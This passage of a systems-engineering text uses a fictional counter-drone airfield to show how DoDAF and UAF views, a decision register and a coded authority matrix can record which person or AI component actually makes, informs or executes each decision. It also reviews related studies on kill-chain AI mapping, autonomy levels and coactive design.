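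The views still depend on careful wording. The responsibilities in the yacht example include "Allocate Resources", which is close to a decision, but also "Save Lives", which is an aim the whole team shares. In the time-ordered diagram, Hause labels nearly every message between posts a "command", including the pilot's report to a superior, so the label doesn't identify who can give orders to whom. A real project could easily copy these shortcomings from the teaching example.

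The Object Management Group's *Unified Architecture Framework (UAF) Domain Metamodel Version 1.3* (2024) still specifies the personnel views. An architect using UAF can start the register from its posts and responsibilities, while one using DoDAF would start from OV-4 and probably add HV-C and HV-D.

### The airfield's register

With these views in hand, the architect can compile the register in four passes:

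1. Go through the activities and system functions, and list every choice that could change what happens to a drone.
2. Find who or what makes each choice now, and split any mixed performer into separate posts and programs.
3. Look for the order, contract or rule that gives the holder the right to choose.
4. Name the accountable post, and ask whoever fills it to confirm the row.

Five decisions are enough to show the method, but a full register for the airfield would include more, such as the instructions given to the language model.

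| | Decision | Holder in practice | Source of authority | Rule that applies | Accountable post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Set the score below which the filter drops tracks | Supplier's engineer | None on record | None on how to choose the score | Base commander |
| D2 | Judge a track hostile | No post; the classifier in practice | None on record | None on what score counts as hostile | Base commander |
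| D3 | Start jamming | Duty officer | Base commander's standing orders | Jamming needs the duty officer's approval, except under D5 | Base commander |
| D4 | Stop jamming | Duty officer | Base commander's standing orders | Jamming continues until the duty officer ends it | Base commander |
| D5 | Allow jamming without approval under set conditions | Base commander | Command of the airfield | The written conditions, with a start and end date | Base commander |

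The last column is the same in every row, which fits the commander's position but could be misleading, because a commander who has never heard of D1 can't explain it afterwards. The confirmation in the fourth pass should be a dated signature for each row, so that the commander has to read about the threshold before accepting responsibility for it.

**D1** came from the list of system functions because the activities did not show it. The remedy is for the base commander to choose the threshold using evidence, or to authorise someone else to do so. Suppose the supplier flies 200 test drones past the sensors, and six score under 0.3 while 14 score under 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 would miss 3 per cent of such drones. Raising it to 0.4 would miss 7 per cent but put fewer birds on the duty officer's screen. A commander can weigh this trade-off without knowing how the classifier works.

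Writing "duty officer" in the empty cell for **D2** would create a case of nominal human control. Architects are most likely to be tempted to fill in this row because the officer approves the jamming. However, the officer sees only a summary and a recommendation that both depend on the classifier's score, and so has little basis for a separate judgment. The entry would be accurate if the officer had independent evidence, such as a camera image, and time to look at it. Alternatively, the base commander could approve a rule that tracks above a certain score count as hostile, which would make D2 a delegated decision held by the commander.

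The duty officer holds both D3 (starting the jammer) and D4 (stopping it), but they need separate rows because a single row called "control jamming" would hide two differences. If the officer is distracted and does nothing, the jammer stays off at D3 but stays on at D4. The officer also needs to know what the drone is before starting the jammer, but has to check whether the drone is still a threat and whether the jammer is disrupting the base's own radio links when deciding to stop it.

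**D5** is a decision about who makes another decision. The architect can write its conditions in OV-6a, for example: "If three or more tracks scoring at least 0.9 are within one kilometre of the runway, jamming may start without the duty officer's approval." While this rule is in force and its conditions hold, the software starts the jammer, and D3 becomes a delegated decision held by the base commander. The register needs to show both arrangements for D3, and an investigator would need a record of when the rule was in force.

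The rule also makes the gap in D2 more serious. When the duty officer approves each use of the jammer, the officer can at least question the classifier's score. Under D5 nobody can, so the commander should settle who holds D2 before allowing the rule.

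## Tracing model outputs to the decisions they shape

The register shows that the duty officer decides whether to start jamming (D3), but not what the officer knows at that moment. Everything on the officer's screen has passed through six programs, and an investigator needs to follow it back through each of them. Two DoDAF systems views help with this. SV-4 is a diagram of functions and the data that flow between them, and SV-6 is a table with the details of each exchange. Both need additions before they can show how an AI output shaped a decision.

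### Functions and flows in SV-4

An architect can draw SV-4 as a tree of functions or as a data-flow diagram, in which arrows connect functions to each other and to data stores. Only the data-flow diagram lets a reader follow a result from one program to the next. The Department of Defense intends SV-4 to cover human functions as well as system functions. The department's *SvcV-4* describes a matching view for services in almost the same words, so the method also works for a language model that the supplier hosts elsewhere.

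To trace the decision about the drone that scored 0.72, a reader would start at the officer's approval and follow the arrows back through the recommendation and the summary to the classifier's score and the original detections. This works because the programs always run in the same order. If an agent chose which steps to run and in what order, the reader would need a log of the steps it took each time.

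The diagram can show the duty officer as an outside source or destination of data, which the Department of Defense allows to stand for the person who uses the system. The officer is then a box at the edge of the diagram where the summaries arrive, and the reader can't see what the officer does with them. Alternatively, the diagram can give the officer and the engineer their own swim lanes. The officer's lane would contain "read the summary" and "approve or refuse jamming", and the engineer's would contain "set the threshold", with an arrow taking the value 0.3 to the filter.

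One purpose of SV-4 is to check that every function receives the inputs it requires. The second drone shows the limits of this check, because no function requires the tracks that the filter drops. The language model still receives the tracks it requires, so the diagram looks complete. The architect should therefore draw a second arrow from the filter to a data store called "discarded tracks". If the software keeps no such store, the arrow should lead to a box marked "deleted", so an investigator knows there is nothing to recover.

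### Six extra fields for SV-6

The Department of Defense's *SV-6* lists details of each exchange, mostly about delivery, such as how often it happens, how quickly, in what format and with what security. A row could show that each track reaches the language model within 50 milliseconds and in the right format without explaining what the track's score means. The list also includes accuracy, but an architect could fill that in by recording only that a drone's position is correct to within five metres.

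The Department of Defense doesn't prescribe the column headings, so an architect can add columns. Six would cover most of what an investigator needs to know about an AI output.

| Added field | What to enter | Example: the filter's output |
|---|---|---|
| Score or category | The form of the result and what it means | A score from 0.3 to 1; nobody has checked it against what the objects turned out to be |
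| Uncertainty | How often the result is wrong, and why | Six of 200 test drones scored under 0.3; no tests in fog |
| Threshold | The cut-off, with a link to the register | 0.3; see D1 |
| What was discarded | How much, where it went and for how long | About 900 tracks a day, kept for 30 days |
| Model version | The version of the model and of its settings | Classifier 4.1, settings of 12 January |
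| Source data visible? | Whether the recipient can open the original data | No |

Thresholds and error rates fit DoDAF's data model. The Department of Defense's *Resource Flows* describes an exchange as an activity that produces something, an activity that consumes it and the thing itself. Architects can attach rules and measures to an exchange, so they can record a threshold as a rule and an error rate as a measure.

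SV-6 focuses on exchanges that cross a system's boundary, and DoDAF allows architects to leave out flows between functions of the same system. If they treat the six programs as one counter-drone system, the table might contain only the sensor data going in, the recommendation coming out and the officer's approval, with the filter missing. Architects can avoid this by describing each program as a separate system, since DoDAF lets them divide systems to any level of detail.

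Names also matter, because architects may combine several exchanges into one arrow to keep a diagram simple. The label "tracks" could then hide the filter, as in OV-2. For such cases, the Department of Defense recommends a structured list of names for each level of detail. Here, "scored tracks" and "retained tracks" would be enough. The Department also describes formal documents for critical interfaces, which the responsible authorities on both sides generally sign. If the supplier and the base include the 0.3 threshold in such a document, someone at the base will at least have signed a document that states it.

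SV-6 also covers exchanges that involve no machine, such as verbal orders. Suppose the base commander phones the duty officer to say that anything from the north is probably hostile tonight. That call could affect the officer's decision as much as the planner's recommendation does, so the table needs a row for such calls.

Uncertainty is probably the hardest field to fill in. The classifier might give a score of 0.72 because the image is blurred, or because its training data contained no drones of that type. In the first case the officer could wait for the drone to come closer, but in the second a clearer picture may not help. Zhang, Li and Yue (2026), in *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2*, found that the new version of the Systems Modeling Language (SysML), a standard notation for engineering models, has no built-in way to express such differences. They used a standard from the Object Management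 Group to add one, so an engineer can record whether an uncertainty comes from poor resolution, missing information or chance, and whether it can be reduced. Their model of a car's cruise control, for example, treats a blocked radar and an imprecise camera as different kinds of uncertainty source.

Zhang and colleagues tried the notation on seven cases from the literature, which is reasonable evidence that it can express these distinctions. They also think it could help engineers find uncertainties they would otherwise miss, but acknowledge this needs more evidence.

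### What the software settles before anyone looks

A filter determines which cases a person will consider. Ranking keeps every case on the list, but it can have the same effect when time is short. Suppose five drones are a minute away and the officer needs 15 seconds to read each summary, which leaves time for only four. If the console sorts by the classifier's score, the officer won't read the summary for the lowest-scoring drone, even if that drone is heading for the fuel store. Ranking has no fixed cut-off, so in the threshold field the architect should enter the sorting rule and the number of summaries an officer can read in a minute.

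Merging determines how many objects the system reports. If two drones fly close together, the fusion model may treat them as one, and the officer will approve jamming without knowing about the second. The model could also merge a drone with a nearby flock of birds. The combined track might then move so much like birds that the classifier gives it a low score and the filter drops it. An investigator who looked only at the filter would blame its threshold for a mistake the fusion model made two steps earlier.

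The summary determines which facts reach the officer and how certain they sound. "Probable hostile drone approaching from the north" leaves out the score of 0.72 and the dirt on the camera lens. A link to the original image would let the officer check the summary, if there is time to open it. The supplier's instructions to the language model also affect what is left out. An instruction to keep summaries under 20 words makes the model omit details, so the register should include that instruction and the name of the post that approved it.

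### A day at the airfield

On a typical day, the airfield's sensors produce 1,000 tracks. The console shows the duty officer only those for which the planner recommends jamming.

| What happens | Tracks | Share | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter drops the track | 900 | 90% | The threshold of 0.3 |
| The planner marks it "ignore" or "watch" | 80 | 8% | The planner's rules |
| The planner recommends jamming | 20 | 2% | The duty officer |

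The duty officer therefore sees 2 per cent of the day's tracks. The engineer's choice of 0.3 had already determined what would happen to 90 per cent of them.

The planner's outputs are all called recommendations, but for the 80 tracks in the middle they are in practice decisions, because nobody gets the chance to refuse them. This happens because somebody configured the console to show only recommendations to jam, and that choice needs its own row in the register.

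Some of this selection is clearly necessary. The officer would need more than four hours to read summaries of all 1,000 tracks at 15 seconds each. Reading the 100 that pass the filter would take 25 minutes, spread over the day, compared with five minutes for the 20 the officer is shown. This is a strong reason to drop most of the 900 that fail the filter, but a much weaker reason to hide the other 80 that pass, unless they tend to arrive all at once.

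The 90 per cent is also a share of all tracks, not of drones, and most of the dropped tracks are presumably birds. Suppose that ten of the day's 1,000 tracks are drones that someone ought to stop. In the supplier's test, 3 per cent of drones scored under 0.3. If real drones resemble the test ones, the filter drops 0.3 of them a day, or about two a week. That is one in every 3,000 discarded tracks, so someone who checked 50 discarded tracks at random each day would find a drone about every two months. Checking the tracks that scored just under 0.3 would probably find drones more often, and would include the one that scored 0.29.

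None of this is possible unless the software keeps the tracks it discards. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for business and other information systems, defines levels of autonomy adapted from those for self-driving cars. At its "supervised" level, the software recommends actions from a fixed list, a person decides whether to carry them out, and the system logs every recommendation. The airfield appears to meet this description, but a log of recommendations would contain at most 100 of the day's tracks and none of the 900 discarded.

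Somebody also has to review the store of discarded tracks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates the fixed structure of human oversight from the flows of information that people use to monitor a system and intervene in it. The store is part of the structure, and to make it useful, the architect should add a flow from it to a named post, such as a weekly count and sample for the base commander.

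### The Naval Postgraduate School's mapping

A team of students at the Naval Postgraduate School tried to match AI methods to the steps of a naval engagement. The full study is *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021). The team and its advisers published a shorter version, *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, in March 2023 (Johnson, Green and colleagues). A kill chain is the sequence from detecting a target to attacking it and assessing the result. The team divided it into 28 functions under six headings: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

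The team then scored eight AI methods for each function on four criteria:

- the type of output the function requires;
- the type of learning that the available data allow;
- how far people need to understand the method's workings;
- the number of input variables.

On each criterion, the team gave a method +1 if it suited the function well, 0 if it was usable but not ideal, and -1 if it was unsuitable, so totals could range from -4 to +4. For the function "confirm impact", clustering, which groups similar data, scored 4, while neural networks scored -1. These judgments were subjective, so another team might have produced a different map.

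The final map includes only four methods. Clustering came out best for 11 functions, association, which finds if-then rules in data, for seven, and linear regression, which predicts a quantity, for six. Logistic regression, which predicts a category, shared the other four with association. The map assigns no functions to neural networks, the technology behind language models, so it is of limited use for a system like the airfield's.

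The map also doesn't record who decides. It assigns association to "verify rules of engagement" and "issue order", but a reader can't tell whether the software would issue the order or suggest it to a commander. Johnson and colleagues say they aim to support tactical decisions, not necessarily to replace the people who make them, and they expect engineers to choose the level of automation during design. Leaving that choice until then is fair for early research, but the map also gives linear regression the functions "sort" and "prioritize target/threat", and whoever sets those formulas influences which threat a commander considers first. A column naming the responsible post would be useful there too.

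Johnson and colleagues also point out that the scoring is limited because it treats the functions as independent. In a real engagement, a mistake in "classify" would carry through to "prioritize" and "select attack option", even if each method suited its own function well.

Burns and colleagues also drew some DoDAF views, and wrote that their OV-5a, a tree of the 28 functions, "clearly delineated lines of responsibility". A tree can show that "issue order" is part of "engage", but this one doesn't assign the functions to posts. The official DoDAF text makes a similar claim only for OV-5 in combination with OV-2. The team's OV-6c, which puts events in time order, was more helpful. It followed an imagined ballistic missile attack and highlighted several events that depended on critical decisions.

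Simulations by an earlier student team, summarised by Burns and colleagues, suggest that a decision may not always have the same holder. The team divided an engagement into 17 tasks and tested three scenarios. In the slowest, people had just under 59 minutes and did everything themselves. In the fastest, software had 1.5 minutes for all 17 tasks, or about five seconds each, and succeeded in 83.5 per cent of runs. In the middle scenario, people and software shared 9.7 minutes. Every run of it failed at first, but every run succeeded after the team redistributed the time, automated more of the work and accepted more risk. Some rows in a register therefore need a condition, such as "the duty officer, if the drone is more than 30 seconds away".

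### Raz and Torkjazi's method for adding autonomy

Raz and Torkjazi (2024), in *Model-Based Systems Engineering (MBSE) Methodology for Integrating Autonomy*, used UAF for a different problem: how to add autonomous machines to a "system of systems", a group of separate systems that work together. UAF supplies views but no method for producing them, so they adapted the steps of an established engineering method. The architect:

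1. studies what stakeholders need and which existing systems autonomous ones could replace;
2. works out the functions and connections that a replacement would require;
3. defines a logical structure, without choosing equipment;
4. compares real equipment, with different levels of autonomy, that could fill it.

In one example, a search-and-rescue service wants to save fuel. The analysis identified the helicopter as the system to replace and showed that replacing it would also affect mission time and availability. The candidate replacements were a drone that navigates by itself and one that also recognises what is in its images.

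The method is good at keeping several designs in one model, but it shows little about who makes the decisions. None of the views that Raz and Torkjazi list comes from UAF's Personnel viewpoint. They also define a level of autonomy by how many parts of the logical structure the equipment can take over. Automating the decision to drop a track would therefore add as much to the airfield's autonomy as automating the track's summary, although only dropping the track removes a drone from human attention.

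The same gap affects the failure analysis in *A Systems Engineering Methodology for Integrating Autonomy with System of Systems*. Torkjazi and Raz (2024) used a Bayesian network, which links causes and effects by probability, to find out why a design might perform badly. For a case of poor availability, the network gave a 68 per cent probability to the availability of the searching unit and 26 per cent to slow repairs of one drone's interface. Both are properties of equipment. If a manager had postponed the repairs to save money, the network could show that decision only if someone had included it as a variable.

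A later presentation comes closer to recording human roles. Torkjazi (2024), in *A Systems Engineering Methodology for Integrating Autonomy with System of Systems*, set out seven levels of autonomy and marked each function at each level as "operator" or "autonomous". The software takes over the functions in this order:

| Function | Lowest level at which software does it |
|---|---|
| Take images | 2 |
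| Fly | 3 |
| Analyse images | 4 |
| Confirm the target | 5 |
| Plan the route | 5 |
| Plan the rescue | 6 |
| Carry out the rescue | 7 |

At level 4, the software analyses the images and the operator confirms the target. The operator makes a real decision about anyone the software finds, but has nothing to confirm if the software overlooks a swimmer, just as the duty officer has nothing to approve when the filter drops a track. "Operator" could also mean the drone's pilot, an image analyst or the rescue coordinator, and an investigator would need to know which.

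### Newer work on SysML and UAF

*A Compositional Approach to Creating Architecture Frameworks* (Heyn, Knauss and Pelliccione, 2022) describes two workshops held in 2021 with 11 specialists from industry and universities. One need that emerged was for extra views to describe the AI model itself. The discussion started from a general standard for connected devices, not DoDAF, but DoDAF has no standard view for an AI model either.

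*Model-Based Systems Engineering Framework for SysML-Driven Design of Autonomous UAVs* (Angadi, Budda and colleagues, 2026) connects a drone's requirements to its functions, and those functions to the programs that run on it. Each block in the SysML model corresponds to a program in ROS 2, a widely used software system for robots, and each flow of data corresponds to a named channel between programs. A similar link at the airfield would let an investigator trace the "retained tracks" arrow to the recorded messages. None of the framework's four layers is devoted to posts, so an architect would still have to add the person who relies on those messages.

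Missing information becomes riskier when AI systems read the architecture model. Gower (2026), in *Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE*, tested this on a public SysML v2 reconstruction of the Apollo 11 mission. The model is excellent by current standards, but it lacked information about how values were derived, how certain they were and where they came from, and an AI reader filled the gaps from its training data. Similarly, an investigator who asked an AI assistant why the airfield's threshold is 0.3 might be told that the supplier wanted fewer false alarms, which is plausible even though nobody recorded a reason. This is another reason to write "none on record" in the register instead of leaving a blank. Gower also proposes checking anything an AI contributes before it enters the model.

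UAF has changed only a little. Version 1.3 became the formal version in April 2026, according to the Object Management Group's page on the standard, *Unified Architecture Framework* (2026). Its modelling language still builds on the older form of SysML, which extends UML, a general software notation, whereas SysML v2 has a new foundation. The uncertainty notation from Zhang and colleagues would therefore probably need translating before an architect could use it in a UAF model. Until someone translates it, adding the six fields by hand is simpler.

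## Recording authority in a traceability matrix

The register shows who holds each decision at the airfield, while SV-4 and SV-6 show what the programs pass to one another. A reader would have to combine all three to see which programs and posts take part in a particular decision, and how. Two DoDAF tables, SV-5a and SV-5b, link work to whatever supports it, and with some changes they can bring this information together.

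### What SV-5a and SV-5b record

SV-5a links the operational activities in OV-5 to the system functions in SV-4. An activity is what someone needs to do, and a function is how a particular resource does it. For example, the function "score each track from 0 to 1" supports the activity "assess tracks". According to DoD's *SV-5a* web page, the activities usually go on one axis and the functions on the other, with an X, a date or a phase in each linked cell. One activity can depend on several functions, and one function can support several activities.

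Architects can also use coloured circles to show how far the software has progressed. Red means the function is only planned, yellow means it works in part or has not reached the field, and green means users in the field have all of it. DoD warns architects to put a clear date on any such table so readers can tell when it is out of date.

The main purpose of SV-5a is to check requirements. It lets a reader trace each function back to something users asked for, and spot gaps and overlaps. Architects may add optional notes on the performers who carry out the activities or functions.

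SV-5b lists whole systems where SV-5a lists functions, and it can serve as a summary of SV-5a. In its web text on SV-5b, the Department of Defense also allows architects to hide the systems, so that the table shows only which performers carry out which activities. This is probably the closest any standard DoDAF view comes to a table of who does what. However, the 2015 edition of Volume II redefines SV-5b as a table of systems and capabilities, and its entry doesn't mention hiding the systems. If a contract requires "an SV-5b", it could therefore mean either table, and the architect should ask which.

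### What an X leaves out

In Volume II, the Department of Defense prescribes nothing for SV-5a "beyond an existence predicate", which means a link must exist but can be of any kind. An X is correct if a system does something that overlaps with the activity. For the activity "start jamming", the classifier supplies a score, the planner makes a recommendation and the jammer sends the signal, but all three get the same X.

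The coloured circles show only whether the software is ready, so they don't help with this. A green circle for the classifier means it is installed and working, but a hurried reader could think someone has approved its use.

A blank cell is ambiguous too. According to the Department of Defense (DoD), it can mean either that nobody plans to support the activity with a system or that the activity and the function are unrelated. This matters most for activities that people perform entirely by themselves. DoD accepts that such activities exist, and their rows will be blank. But because people use the table to look for gaps, a planner could see the blank row for "decide whether to allow automatic jamming" and conclude that the project still has to buy software for it.

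Notes on performers would add the duty officer's name to the row for "start jamming", but wouldn't show whether the officer makes the decision or only carries out someone else's order. Volume II's list of what SV-5a may contain doesn't mention people in roles, although the list for SV-4 does. The SV-5a list also excludes services, so a language model that the supplier hosts elsewhere would have to go in a separate table, SvcV-5. A single table with the officer, the classifier and a hosted language model would therefore have to be a fit-for-purpose view.

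Such a view can still borrow from official practice by using symbols or colours to show authority. The Department of Defense suggests them for SvcV-3b, a table of how services interact, to show things like the status or secrecy level of each link. It leaves the choice of symbols to the architect and asks only for a key.

### A coded matrix for the airfield

A coded matrix has a code in each cell in place of the X. Six codes cover the parts that a component or post can play in a decision:

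| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | Informs: supplies facts, a score or a summary |
| R | Recommends: proposes an action that someone else can refuse |
| D | Decides: makes the choice on the occasion |
| V | Can veto: can stop an action that would otherwise go ahead |
| E | Executes: carries out a choice that someone else has made |
| A | Answers for: has to explain the result afterwards |

A dash means the component or post has no part in the decision, and a question mark means nobody has yet found out whether it has one. With these two signs, the architect never needs to leave a cell blank.

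The next table maps the five decisions in the register against the six software components and the three posts, which makes 45 cells. Each decision appears first with plain X's and then with codes. The plain version shows more than a standard SV-5a because it includes the posts.

| Decision | Version | Detector | Fusion model | Classifier | Filter | Language model | Planner | Engineer | Duty officer | Base commander |
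|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 Set the filter's threshold | Plain | | | | X | | | X | | X |
| | Coded | – | – | – | E | – | – | D | – | A |
| D2 Judge a track hostile | Plain | X | X | X | | | | | | X |
| | Coded | I | I | D | – | – | – | – | – | A |
| D3 Start jamming | Plain | X | X | X | X | X | X | | X | X |
| | Coded | I | I | I | I | I | R, or D under D5 | – | D | A |
| D4 Stop jamming | Plain | X | X | X | X | X | | | X | X |
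| | Coded | I | I | I | I | I | – | – | D | A |
| D5 Allow jamming without approval | Plain | | | | | | X | | | X |
| | Coded | – | – | – | – | – | E | – | – | D, A |

In the plain version, D3 has eight identical X's, so a reader cannot tell who normally decides. The coded row shows that the duty officer does, and that the planner decides instead when the base commander's conditions for automatic jamming are met.

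The filter has an E for D1 because it applies a number the engineer chose. It has an I for D3 because it passes tracks towards the duty officer. The tracks it drops never reach D3, so anyone looking into the drone that scored 0.29 has to start from D1. A full matrix would also have a column for the jammer, which isn't one of the six components. That column would have an E for both D3 and D4.

The planner has no part in D4 because it can recommend only ignoring, watching or jamming. The duty officer therefore gets advice on when to start the jammer but none on when to stop it. The supplier may have had a good reason for this, but the base commander should at least know about it.

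The table contains no V, so nobody at the airfield has a veto over any of the five decisions. That would change if the supplier made jamming start after ten seconds unless the duty officer objected. For D3, the planner's code would become D in all conditions and the duty officer's would change from D to V, but the plain row would keep the same eight X's. The V would not show whether ten seconds is long enough for the officer to use the veto.

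Modelling software can produce the plain version directly. No Magic's *UAF Plugin 2021x Refresh1 Documentation* describes SV-5a as an editable matrix with functions as rows and activities as columns. For the coded version, an architect would need to define a separate kind of link for each code or keep the codes in a spreadsheet. A spreadsheet is easier to start with but can become inconsistent with the rest of the architecture description. Either way, the matrix needs a date and a software version, for the same reason that a table of coloured circles does.

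### Rules that a computer can check

Because the codes are so simple, a computer can check the matrix for missing or conflicting entries. Three rules are a reasonable start:

1. Each row has exactly one D.
2. Each row has exactly one A, and it belongs to a post.
3. If a program has the D, the register gives the rule it follows and the post that issued the rule.

The first two need only a count of the letters in each row. The third also needs a look at the register.

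D2 fails the third rule because the classifier has the D and the register gives no rule for it to follow. D3 fails the first rule because it has two deciders, the duty officer and, under the conditions in D5, the planner. Splitting D3 into two rows fixes this. The duty officer decides in D3a, when the conditions do not hold, and the planner decides in D3b, when they do. D3b satisfies the third rule because the planner follows the commander's written rule.

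D1 passes all three, even though it is the decision that kept the second drone off the duty officer's screen. It has one decider, the engineer, and one accountable post, the base commander. The third rule doesn't apply because the engineer isn't a program. But nobody gave the engineer the right to choose the threshold, so a fourth rule is necessary:

4. If a post has the D, the register gives the source of its authority.

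With this rule added, only D4 and D5 pass every check that applies to them.

| Rule | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One decider | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 2. One accountable post | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3. A rule and an issuing post for any program that decides | – | Fail | Pass | – | – |
| 4. A source of authority for any post that decides | Fail | – | Pass | Pass | Pass |

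All five rows pass the second rule because the architect put the base commander in every one. The computer could also check each row of the register for the commander's dated signature, but it could not check whether the commander understood what they were signing.

More seriously, a false entry can pass as easily as a true one. The quickest way to make D2 pass every check is to move the D from the classifier to the duty officer and cite the standing orders, even though the officer's control would then be nominal. To make this harder, the architect can require each D to cite the SV-4 function where the choice happens, so that a reviewer can inspect it. For D2, the reviewer would find the classifier's scoring function and nothing in the duty officer's lane.

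Volume II has a similar safeguard. The Department of Defense doesn't allow SV-5a to introduce an activity missing from OV-5b or a function missing from SV-4. If the architect follows this rule in the coded matrix, "set the threshold" has to appear in OV-5b before it can have a row, so someone reading only the operational views will also see it.

### RACI and the Human View's task-role matrix

Many organisations already use a responsibility assignment matrix, usually called RACI after its four codes. For each task, it shows who is responsible (does the work), who is accountable for the result, who is consulted beforehand and who is informed. The usual advice is to have only one accountable person per task, and the second rule above follows this advice.

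RACI is familiar and quick to fill in, but it suits this problem poorly. "Responsible" covers both making a choice and carrying it out. In D1, the engineer would be responsible and the base commander accountable, which looks normal and hides the fact that the engineer had no authority to choose the number. "Accountable" is also ambiguous, since in many organisations the accountable person has to approve the work as well as answer for it. On that reading, D3 would suggest that the commander approves each use of the jammer.

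The codes for information also have opposite meanings, since "informed" in RACI marks whoever receives information and "informs" in the coded matrix marks whoever supplies it. Copying the letter I from an existing RACI table would therefore get those cells backwards. RACI has one advantage here, because it shows who has to be told about a decision and the coded matrix doesn't. At the airfield, it would be useful to know whether anyone tells the base commander when the engineer changes the threshold.

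The NATO Human View can supply a task-role matrix, which matches the human tasks in HV-C to the roles in HV-D. Like HV-C, it omits decisions made by software, so D2 would have no row. An architect can use these roles as columns in the coded matrix, but has to take the programs from SV-4.

### The interdependence table of coactive design

Coactive design is a method for planning how people and robots will work together. Its main tool is an interdependence analysis table. In *Coactive Design* (2014), Matthew Johnson developed this table from older ways of breaking jobs into tasks. It lists tasks, their subtasks and the capacities each subtask requires, such as knowledge, skills or sensing ability. The remaining columns set out different ways to divide the work. In each, one team member performs the task and the others may support it, and colours show how well each member could perform or support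 it.

| Colour | For the performer | For a supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Can do some of it, but needs help | Has to help if the task is to succeed |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

For example, a robot that sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug is marked yellow for that task. One that can lift 50 pounds is marked orange for lifting a heavier load, and one that has no means of opening a door is marked red for opening doors.

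The combination of colours can expose a single point of failure, where the performer is less than fully reliable and nobody can help. The airfield's filter is one. It is yellow because it would have dropped 3 per cent of drones in the supplier's test. The duty officer is red as a supporter because the officer never sees the dropped tracks and so can't correct a mistake. The architect could therefore identify the filter as a weak point from the coactive table without knowing who chose the threshold.

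It wouldn't show that the choice lacked authority, though. The colours measure whether someone can do a task, much as HV-D's access levels do, so the engineer would be marked green for "set the threshold".

Early in a project, an architect can use the coactive table to compare arrangements, such as one where a planner recommends and an officer decides, and one where the officer decides from a camera image alone. Once the project team has chosen an arrangement, the coded matrix records who has the authority to decide.

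The coactive method also helps answer the two of the six questions that the register leaves out. For each relationship in the table, Matthew Johnson asks what each side needs to observe and predict about the other, and how it can direct the other. The answers about observing help show what the holder of a decision sees, and those about directing help show who can stop the process. He also warns that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, so giving the duty officer all 1,000 of the day's tracks would not be an improvement.

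A robot described in Fong's 2001 thesis shows why some decisions need more than one row. It could ask a person questions such as "Can I drive through?", but if the person didn't answer in time, it made the decision itself. Because the decider depended on how quickly the person replied, a single row would fail the first rule, as D3 does. Using one row for answers in time and another for late or missing answers would solve this.

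### The Marine Corps study of an aircraft-launched drone

*USMC Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft* (Drake, Gatlin and colleagues, 2022), by five US Army officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, applies the coactive table to a military mission. In this mission, a future crewed Marine Corps aircraft launches a drone in flight. The drone looks for targets, and the aircraft or other forces attack them. A ground control station supports both the aircraft and the drone. The team also drew several DoDAF views, including an OV-5b of the reconnaissance.

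The team made the drone the performer, with the aircraft and the ground station as supporters. It filled in 17 tables for tasks from planning the mission to reviewing it, and derived 50 requirements from them. Each requirement has a label showing whether it concerns observing, predicting or directing. For example, the drone must be able to observe the state of the aircraft's weapons, and the aircraft and ground station must be able to edit the drone's reports before sending them up the chain of command.

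This shows that the method can turn a general idea such as "teamwork" into specific requirements, but it is less useful for finding out who decides to attack. Drake and colleagues assume in the text that the aircraft would be "the ultimate deciding factor", with help from the ground station. The aircraft has a crew of two, so this doesn't establish whether the pilot or the co-pilot makes the final decision. The layout of the planned simulator doesn't settle it either, because the screen for directing the drone is at the co-pilot's station but both crew members can talk to the ground station. A coded matrix would need separate columns for the pilot and co-pilot, and a single D for the attack.

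The team recognised that authority needed more work. One of the 50 requirements is for the Marine Corps to write a policy on autonomous lethal decisions before it uses the drone, and another is for a procedure for granting authority over the drone. Neither requirement specifies which post should grant that authority.

One decision in the study also resembles the airfield's filter. To avoid overloading the crew, Drake and colleagues wanted the drone to hold back signs of a low-priority target while the crew was busy, but to report anything that might endanger the aircraft immediately. This is sensible, but software would then determine what the crew learned and when. None of the 50 requirements names a post to set the priorities or define "busy". In a coded matrix, "hold back a report" would have its own row, with a D for the drone, and would fail the third rule until someone issued those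 definitions.

The team designed an experiment to test the arrangement but left it for later researchers to run. Forty participants would work in crews of two. Half the crews would control the drone completely, while the other half would receive its recommendations and approve changes to its route. The planned measurements include detection range, time to engage a target and heart rate. They don't include how often crews rejected recommendations or whether they were right to do so, which would be the most direct evidence that the crews' approval made a difference.

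### Whether anyone would read a large matrix

The airfield's matrix has 45 cells, and 21 of them are dashes. A real programme could easily have 300 decisions and 80 components and posts, which would make 24,000 cells. Nobody will read a table that size, and it could do harm if people assume someone else has checked it. The study by Drake and colleagues is far smaller, but a requirement for backup communications already appears in it four times.

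Most people would need only a small part of the table. An investigator needs the row for one decision. A new duty officer needs one column, which at the airfield has two entries apart from dashes. The project's managers mainly need the rows that fail a check. If one row in 20 failed, a table of 300 rows would leave them 15 to discuss, which is few enough for a meeting.

Architects will also want to shorten the table by merging columns, as SV-5b does when it summarises SV-5a. It is safest to keep every code when merging, because the merged cell may otherwise lose the one that matters. For example, if the six programs became a single column called "counter-drone system", the cell for D2 should read "I, D", since two programs inform and a third decides. If an architect kept only the most common code, "I", the summary would omit the classifier's decision.

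None of this fully answers the objection. The checks pick out rows that are incomplete or inconsistent, so a false row that is complete and consistent will pass, and probably nobody will read it. Somebody would have to compare a sample of the passing rows with what people at the base do. That takes time, and a small project might do better to write a register of its ten most important decisions instead of a matrix.

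### Decisions that people share

Another objection is that many decisions don't belong to one person, so requiring one accountable post will produce false entries. In some cases, the architect can solve this by dividing the decision into smaller ones. For instance, the choice of threshold depends on both the supplier's tests and the base commander's judgment. The supplier's engineer can answer for whether the tests were sound, and the commander for choosing 0.3 based on the results. An investigator would want to put these questions to different people.

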